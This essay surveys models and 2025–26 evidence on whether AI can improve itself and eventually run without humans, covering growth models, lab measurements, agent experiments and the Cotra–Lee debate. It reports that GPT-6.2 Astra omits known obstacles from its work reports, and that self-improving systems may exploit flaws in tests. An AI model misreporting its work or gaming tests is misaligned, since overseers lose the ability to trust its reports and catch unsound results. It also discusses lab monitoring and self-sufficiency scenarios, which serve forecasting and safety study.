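A version of the causal claim is therefore true for a singularity in the strict sense, which can't happen if people delay every generation by at least some fixed amount, however small. But a minimum length for training runs would also rule it out. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, and he isn't sure that anyone in the field expects infinite growth. So a strict singularity probably wouldn't happen even if no people were involved.

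Tadepalli's result doesn't contradict the theorem, because his model has no delays and the human work needed for each further doubling shrinks toward zero. People always have some work to do, but it delays each generation less and less.

Ord finds a less extreme course plausible. As AI takes over more of the research, generations get shorter and growth speeds up. Growth becomes steady once generations can't get any shorter, then levels off as AI nears some limit. The shortest possible generation depends on what is being improved. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, finding a better training method can take months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making lithography could take decades. If every generation requires some human work, the steady growth rate is lower, but AI can still improve a great deal during the acceleration before it.

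### When a runaway phase ends

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder it makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could make researchers 6 percent more productive, but only half of that gain remains after testing, training and deployment. If the improvement also makes the next steps 2 percent harder, the ratio of gain to added difficulty is 3 percent to 2 percent, or 1.5. When the ratio is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, just as a nuclear chain reaction grows when the reactor's multiplication factor is above 1.

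Burtsev counts people as part of the system that improves itself, so a ratio above 1 doesn't require people to be absent. A laboratory whose staff quickly check and combine the results of AI research may pass most of the benefit on to the next AI model, while one that runs without people may pass on very little if its results fail their tests or nobody can run them safely. This follows from how he set up his model and isn't evidence that people could keep up in practice. He notes that human review can become a bottleneck as the amount of AI work grows, which would lower the ratio.

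In his basic model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so fast progress doesn't prove that AI is driving itself. The length of the development cycle limits how fast the effects can grow. With a ratio of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, the effects can grow by at most 50% every six months, however fast the research is.

A runaway phase can also end without anyone stopping it. Burtsev assumes that each approach to building AI has a limit, and that progress becomes increasingly hard near it. Unless the benefit of each improvement also grows without limit, the ratio must eventually fall below 1. A major discovery could move the limit and start another runaway phase.

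He illustrates this with five scenarios, all of which would reach human-level general AI in 24 years without any feedback from AI. He chose that figure to match surveys of experts. He also chose the strengths of the feedback, so the results show how the model behaves and aren't forecasts.

| Feedback strength | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence | When the ratio is above 1 |
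|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 | Never |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 | Never |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 | For a while before human-level AI |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 | Until partway from human-level AI to superintelligence |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 | Until after superintelligence |

Growth can produce a takeoff even if it later stops feeding itself. In the third scenario, the runaway phase ends before AI reaches human level, yet superintelligence follows in about 12 years instead of 72. In the last scenario, AI goes from human level to superintelligence within six months, and the runaway phase ends only after that. Even in the second scenario, where growth never feeds itself, the gap between the two levels shrinks by about 19 years.

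Burtsev also finds that several laboratories can be above the threshold together even when none is above it alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 more at the same laboratory and 0.5 at the other. Each laboratory's own factor is below 1, but every improvement leads to 1.2 others in total, so progress at the two together feeds itself. This is closer to the takeoff of a whole economy that Hanson expected than to his local singularity. The growth would continue only as long as the laboratories kept learning from each other.

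### Whether computing power is the real bottleneck

A shortage of chips could hold back research even if the need for people didn't. AI researchers need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a larger AI workforce may just wait longer to run experiments. A reader of Yudkowsky's blog raised much the same problem in 2008.

Suppose half of a 100-day project goes into waiting for experiments. If AI does the other half 50 times as fast, the project takes 51 days, so research is only about twice as fast. Eth and Davidson reply, according to a summary by Forethought, which published their report, that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power that experiments need, so each chip can run more of them. If an experiment needs a tenth of the computing power and finishes ten times as fast, the waiting falls to 5 days. The project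 then takes 6 days, and research is almost 17 times as fast.

That reply works if researchers can keep learning what they need from cheaper experiments. But some ideas help small models and not large ones. If researchers have to test their ideas on models as large as the best current ones, and the best models keep growing, the savings may not be enough.

The evidence on whether computing power and research labour can replace each other is weak. Tadepalli reports that estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu range from not at all to easily. No substitution would support the objection, while easy substitution would largely remove it. His own model covers only the computing power that AI researchers use to think. It leaves out computing power for experiments, which he describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so his conditions for a runaway may be too easy to meet.

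Eth and Davidson also consider the time needed to train each new model, which could be months. They argue that better algorithms can shorten training too, which might let progress keep accelerating. Ord accepts that this could speed up growth for some time, but expects training to reach a minimum length. Growth could then continue at a very fast but steady rate, as with the human delay.

Replacing people would not remove these obstacles. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became roughly 100 billion times as fast after the Second World War without making the economy grow faster. Power plants improved much less over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. Growth in an economy run entirely by machines could still be limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve. AI also might not discover new ideas more easily than people do once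 the easy ones are gone.

If software can't run away on a fixed number of chips, a takeoff depends on how fast the world can build more of them. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and that the effective supply grows by about 28 percent a year. In his third scenario, software alone would take 12 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the world starts with eight times the computing power that human-level AI needs, chips don't slow this down. If it starts with only twice as much, the supply has to grow fiftyfold, which takes almost 16 years. People currently run the factories and construction sites that determine that growth rate, so they might affect a takeoff mainly through the supply of chips rather than through the research itself.

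## How far AI research sustains itself, as measured in 2025 and 2026

The growth models do not establish how strongly AI feeds back into AI research in practice. If the feedback sustained itself, AI progress would keep speeding up even if a company never added another chip or hired another researcher. Tadepalli uses this definition and requires the acceleration to last as AI improves, so a one-time jump in speed does not count.

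Nobody has observed a laboratory under those conditions. Research staff at the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, and the laboratories have also bought many more chips. In Jones's model, a research staff that grows at a constant rate produces steady technological growth even without AI. Steady progress is therefore no evidence that AI sustains its own improvement, and faster progress might come from hiring, chips or an unusually good discovery. To show a self-sustaining loop, researchers would have to subtract the effects of these other causes and find that the remaining progress keeps accelerating.

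### Code, computing time and experiments

AI companies like to report how much of their code AI writes, because code is easy to count, but this share can be much higher than the share of research time AI saves. If coding takes up a fifth of researchers' time and AI does 90 percent of it, researchers save 18 percent of their time, so research is only about 1.2 times as fast. The share of code also can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't show whether progress keeps accelerating. Clark reports a nearly tenfold increase in code at Anthropic, but people may have to check the extra code, and some of it may be of little use.

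OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organization was running AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's total working time. The report describes such figures as hard to interpret because nobody knows how they relate to research progress.

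Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) puts OpenAI's use of agents in October at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

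These figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. The number of experiments per researcher comes a little closer to measuring results. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has tried to measure its research and development as a whole. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright report that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude was not fully autonomous on any part of the work Anthropic measured.

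Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright sorted the work into 378 categories of task, weighted each category by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported the result itself, used its own models to make the ratings, and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads. Even if people no longer had to spend any time on the 26 percent of their work that Claude leads, they could do the rest only about 1.35 times as fast. Since they still supervise Claude, the real gain from those tasks is probably smaller. Still, Claude's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

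OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI used another AI agent to classify whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and it left out cases with uncertain outcomes. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

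A second report under the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of November 2026, gives success rates for agents working alone. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

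The rates vary widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, include further figures from the November report. Some categories are broad and others narrow, so they may overlap.

| Type of work | Tasks that agents completed alone |
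|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI expects the types of work that agents do badly to become the main bottlenecks, and says computing power may become more of a constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. Work that looks finished may also contain mistakes, and people can spend more time finding and correcting them than the task would have taken.

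### Who chooses the direction and has the ideas

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that agents produced for researchers between January and August. That measure probably understates agents' influence on plans, because a recommendation to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

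People exercised this control over the summer. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it with new restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest release models for two weeks. On 7 August, it imposed further restrictions on Astra, then its newest model. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class experiments of this kind fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved most of it to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. So people could stop one line of research, but the total amount of research hardly changed.

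For its November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models had come from. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

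This is weak evidence, because people may misremember who thought of what or prefer to credit themselves. But it suggests AI has begun to contribute to the part of research where OpenAI's staff think they have the clearest advantage. One of them had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long. Others complained that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, and produced low-quality work that needed close review.

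### Two projects without human researchers

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested research judgment more directly in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They used two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the results in training or found them online. The researchers who wrote those papers supplied their main research questions. The agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and AI models, to answer the questions and write their own papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and unambiguously rejected both.

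Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterward. They also had AI systems review their drafts. Those reviews raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of doing better research.

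More computing power might not have helped, since both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent and hours left before the deadline. This supports Tadepalli's doubt that many mediocre researchers can replace a very good one, because adding agents with the same habits might have produced more papers with long lists of caveats.

The experiment covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The results show that agents couldn't be trusted with a whole open-ended project in mid-2026, but not how long that will remain true.

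### The companies' thresholds for self-improvement

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes two thresholds for self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as an excellent mid-career engineer would, compared with what the researcher could do in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting for several months.

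In July 2026, OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the High level, but four months later it judged that GPT-6.2 Astra did. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public. Before expanding the model's use among its own staff, OpenAI better isolated its research environments and built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

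The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists five tests that OpenAI used:

- finding out why a past research experiment at OpenAI failed
- writing a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model to a given accuracy
- improving a trained model on a specified task within a fixed budget
- building models for machine-learning competitions

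These are real parts of AI research, but each has a known answer or a score that the model can try to raise, and the two rejected projects had neither. OpenAI also asked researchers a question that closely follows the definition of High. Of 28 researchers, 27 would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

That is a large benefit, but the High threshold concerns how much AI helps a person. A model could meet it with a multiplication factor well below 1, and would then still depend on a steady supply of human ideas. The Critical threshold comes closer to a self-sustaining process, but a fivefold speedup in research might happen only once, so meeting the threshold wouldn't show that progress would keep accelerating.

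OpenAI's safety assessment, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception", a problem that could weaken any such loop. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. A researcher who checks the work can correct for this, but if the next agent in a chain takes the report at face value, it may build on an unsound result.

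### Whether AI has sped up progress

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration of progress that it could attribute to AI. This criterion excludes brief bursts and speedups from more chips or staff. Anthropic could have reported the same result if AI had made progress 1.5 times as fast.

Answers from OpenAI's staff suggest an effect of about that size. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organization what they would give up, hypothetically, to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Research would speed up by less if people got in each other's way or had to wait for experiments.

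AI capabilities have improved faster in recent years, but not mainly because AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes an April 2026 study that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The study attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed that method, and a new method can speed up progress for a while even if AI does none of the research.

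OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates that the best models from any company have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher, but the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. thezvi thought there were too few data points to tell whether OpenAI's latest models were above the trend or on it.

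Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, prefers a more basic measure, how well a model predicts text and code it didn't see in training. On OpenAI's main test, the error score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A more recent model with a score of about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that progress on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

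This is the most useful of OpenAI's figures for the question because it measures the result of research and roughly separates the causes. It is evidence against the idea that AI was already driving its own progress in 2026. But Pachocki also warned that a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". He based this partly on mathematics, where results began to come quickly once a model was good enough. If AI research has a similar threshold, a small effect today doesn't imply a small effect next year. The comparison is imperfect because a model can check a proof without training anything, while testing an idea about pretraining may require an expensive experiment.

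In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to become 5 to 10 times as strong to produce an explosion.

### An estimate of the returns

Tadepalli examined whether the feedback could become strong enough for a runaway as AI takes over more of the work. His two conditions for a runaway are that efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. He expressed these conditions as ratios that researchers can estimate from existing data, with a threshold of 1.

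He divided the logarithm of AI software's yearly efficiency growth by the logarithm of research staff's yearly growth, which gives the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of staff. His central estimates are that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, for a ratio of 1.07, just above the threshold. Other researchers' published central estimates of this ratio fall between 0.8 and 4.

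Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has measured for the leading models. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. His calculation has four steps:

1. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, which makes it almost seven times as long each year.
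2. Better software accounts for about 46 percent of this growth, measured in doublings, and more computing power for the rest. With chips held constant, the horizon would become about 2.4 times as long each year.
3. Going by the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. If that work starts at 40 percent of the total, one doubling reduces it to 16 percent and a second to 6.5 percent.
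4. At the central value for how easily AI work can replace human work, an elasticity of 0.61, the most research that people could support with unlimited AI labour then rises about 20-fold a year.

That is much faster than the 2.4-fold growth in staff, and the ratio is 3.45. On these estimates, the human share of the work shrinks fast enough, but the supply of AI labour on a fixed number of chips grows only just fast enough.

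Each input is uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from ranges that span the published evidence. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of them, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both together in 49 percent. He stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident in the comparison between the two ratios. The efficiency ratio was lower in 80 percent of the combinations, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle to a runaway.

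Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving. None of the combinations in the fifth with the slowest improvement led to a runaway, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli combined four estimates of the rate. Dividing each by his figure for staff growth shows how much the result depends on which estimate is used.

| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Ratio to staff growth |
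|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed for image classification | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last row is so low because it leaves out improvements that help large models more than small ones. The study behind that estimate traced a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which all but a factor of 2.6 depended on scale. If that is right, much of the past gain in efficiency came from using new methods with ever more computing power, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips couldn't expect to repeat it. The estimate from open models is the closest to what Tadepalli needs because it concerns the cost of running AI instead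 of training it, but it covers less than two years and few models.

The capability estimate has weaknesses that the simulation may not fully reflect. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but OpenAI's success rates range from 25 to 79 percent depending on the type of work. He also takes the spread of task lengths from METR's test tasks, which aren't a sample of what researchers at these companies do. METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, but in October OpenAI's agents working alone still failed at more than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. Company work seems to be much harder for AI than test tasks of the same length. His calculation only requires the horizon to grow at a similar rate on both, and the improvement at OpenAI between March and October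 is consistent with that.

The economists Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty model the same process differently. Their "apple-picking model" treats research as an orchard in which AI can reach all the apples up to a certain height. Tadepalli objects that they assume AI labour is plentiful, which removes the constraint he thinks is most likely to matter. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), by Cunningham and a larger group, does separate efficiency from capability. It focuses on directly measuring how much one quantity responds to another, such as how much research speeds up when AI improves by a given amount. This takes fewer assumptions than building up the answer from individual tasks, but it can make less use of historical data because AI has only recently begun to contribute noticeably to research.

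Naam's estimate puts the feedback far below the threshold and Tadepalli's puts it close, but they describe different stages. Tadepalli's ratios apply when AI does almost all of the research, and he notes that AI supplied only a small share of it in the period his data cover. In the simpler model where research depends on AI labour raised to a power a, growth runs away only if a times r is above 1. As an illustration, if r is 1.07 and a is currently between 0.1 and 0.2, the feedback would have to become about 5 to 9 times as strong to reach that threshold. The loop could be this weak today and still become self-sustaining later, but with r so close to 1, AI would first have to do almost all of the research tasks.

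### Five levels of self-improvement

Because this change is gradual, it is hard to say when AI research stops depending on people. In September 2026, researchers in China proposed a scale for measuring the change, in a paper on "the last AI built by humans" that had not yet been peer-reviewed. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the scale's five levels. At the lower levels, people lead most of the development. At higher levels, AI systems increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they improve how they improve themselves.

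Experiments so far have shown AI research sustaining itself only in limited ways. Earlier in 2026, a system called A-Evolve-Training tried different ways to train a language model with 30 billion parameters, using the results of each round to plan the next. The model's test scores improved modestly over four rounds, which are too few to tell whether such gains would continue or shrink. According to the paper that proposes the scale, a system may also raise its scores by exploiting flaws in the tests, and self-improvement is pointless if developing and testing each new model costs more than the improvement is worth.

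Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, pointed out that the scale describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by people. The evidence from OpenAI fits this, since agents there already monitor most training runs successfully and have begun to contribute ideas, but don't set priorities.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called it "nonsense" that AI would start to produce better and better AI by itself. He argued that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades without designing more powerful successors. In his view, a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

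A self-sustaining process doesn't have to meet the hardware requirement, because it could run on chips that people had already made. Bentley's point is a stronger objection to the idea that AI could do without people altogether. Testing is a more serious obstacle to a self-sustaining process, because a system that can't tell a real improvement from a misleading score will pass its mistakes on to its successors. The agents in the two rejected projects received accurate criticism and still failed to act on it.

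## What AI would need to keep running without people

A research process that improved AI without human help would still run on chips and electricity that people supply. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, proposed a milestone that also covers those supplies. Cotra imagines a population made up of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industries that make and power the chips, and the robots that keep those industries going. This population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself until it reached hard physical limits, even "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

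She wanted a milestone that people couldn't water down. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, she described a panel on which about seven of ten speakers expected AI to be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed them, they retreated to milder meanings of "AGI", or artificial general intelligence. It would be harder to retreat in this way if the milestone were whether the power would stay on after a plague.

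An AI system could have every skill it needs to sustain itself and still fail Cotra's test. Suppose AI could operate robots well enough to build and repair power plants, but utilities still sent human crews. If everyone died, AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a similar test based on ability alone. Cotra's test also depends on deployment, which she considers an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects decades of delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

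In January, she thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She also expected a period when nobody could tell whether it existed, because a few people would still be doing odd jobs in the supply chain and it would be unclear how hard they were to replace.

### From the power supply to the next robot

A population of AIs would first need to keep its hardware running. According to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), large AI sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, and their demand swings fast enough to strain the grid. They also need cooling, which often uses a lot of water. Parts also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software restarted nearly all of the work with little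 human help, but software alone can't physically replace a failed chip.

The population would also have to grow. Cotra expects it could begin by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and build power plants, other buildings and the robots to do all this work. Over longer periods, it would need to replace exhausted materials, cope with its own pollution and survive rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

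Machines already do part of the work at each step.

| Step | What machines do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Balance the grid and adjust the cooling | Repair lines; replace transformers, pumps and servers |
| Mining | Drive trucks and drills at some large mines | Maintain the equipment; run most other mines |
| Silicon wafers | Grow crystals in controlled furnaces and slice them | Maintain the equipment and trace faults |
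| Chips | Carry wafers between machines and process them | Repair and adjust the machines; find the causes of defects |
| Buildings | Some surveying and earthmoving | Most construction work |
| Robots | Cut, weld and wind many of the parts | Much of the assembly and testing |

Machines generally do the repetitive work, while people install them, fix them and deal with surprises. But the table can't show how many people each step needs, and in June 2026 Cotra was still asking for someone to work that out.

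The steps also depend on one another across the world. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles that require the purest quartz, much of which comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists other stages that a few firms dominate and that cannot replace one another, including ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's chip plants, and high-bandwidth memory from a handful of Korean and American companies. It describes the result as interdependence, with no country or company self-sufficient. An online atlas by Globaia divides AI's physical supply chain into 109 stages with 213 dependencies between them. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

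Running every stage of a long chain without people is much harder than running any one stage. Suppose AI had a 99 percent chance of being able to run each of the 109 stages without people. If these chances were unrelated, its chance of being able to run them all would be only about one in three. They probably are related, because a robot that can repair pumps in a power plant can probably repair them in a mine. How far such general skill would reach is one of the main disagreements between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*.

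### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

In June 2026, the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee. Cotra repeated that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. His median estimate was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

Lee bases his forecast mainly on how slowly working machines have spread. Six years earlier he had seen Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon, even though they needed no great breakthrough in hardware. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take. These examples are good evidence of how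 fast human engineers and managers bring robots into use, but they are less informative if AI does most of the engineering in the period he is forecasting, as Cotra expects.

Lee also doubts that today's robots could do the work even with perfect software. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does.

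One way to separate the two problems is to let a person control the robot. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that others have built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees, he adds, farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This supports Cotra for a large share of industrial work. However, employers have mostly used remote control where a person couldn't go, so these cases don't show that such machines would be fast or cheap enough for other work. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

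Better software helps less with physical wear. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* reports that humanoid robots have yet to prove reliable and efficient.

How quickly robots wear out determines whether they can sustain their numbers. Suppose it takes 2,000 hours of robot work to make one robot, including making its parts and materials. A robot that lasts 1,000 hours can do only half the work of replacing itself, so each generation is half as large as the one before, a multiplication factor of 0.5. A robot that lasts 10,000 hours and spends a fifth of them repairing other robots has 8,000 hours left, enough to make four robots, a multiplication factor of 4. The two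 kinds of robot might be equally skilful.

The next dispute is about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from producing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI will be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

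Her first answer is the better one because, on her definition, AI becomes self-sufficient only after companies have put it to work throughout the supply chain, so it doesn't have to restart an industry it has never worked in. That experience matters because trial and error is slow in chipmaking. A wafer with an advanced design spends about three months in the plant, and some mistakes show up only at the end. But Lee isn't sure that companies have such a strong reason to automate, since saving a few thousand salaries wouldn't transform a chip plant's profits. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replied that a shortage of trained staff holds up new plants in the United States, and Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. If AI could supply the missing expertise, it would be worth far more than the salaries it saved.

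Collier then asked about the thousands of less glamorous products further up the supply chain, for which nobody has much reason to train a dedicated AI system. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the work of making these products at about the same time. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but coding, conversation and essay writing arrived together, from models trained on very broad data. Lee instead expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of the work and keep hiring people for the rest. He argues that for most tasks, a simple machine bolted to the floor can do 90 percent of the job more cheaply than a humanoid can, if a person sets the box of parts beside it.

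Even if machines did 99 percent of the work in every industry, AI would still depend on people in a great many places, because the remaining work would be spread over the whole planet. People cut timber, climb telephone poles to replace cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

Cotra thinks AI might bypass all of this with a technology closer to biology. Very intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Bacteria show that self-copying on this scale is possible, but no bacterium runs an AI program. Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Engineers have made aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near making one that is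 as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He grants that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution but suspects it could take decades. Here they disagree mostly about how quickly superhuman intelligence could produce new physical technology, and there is no direct evidence about that.

### How many robots, and how soon

Both of them would change their forecasts if humanoid robot output grew unexpectedly fast or slowly. If factories make 10,000 this year and output doubles every year, it will take a little over 13 years to reach 100 million a year.

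| Starting output per year | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50,000 | 11 years | 5.5 years |

Lee guesses that going from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years, which is roughly in line with the yearly doubling. So he and Cotra may disagree less about how fast production could grow than about whether today's robots are good enough for that growth to count.

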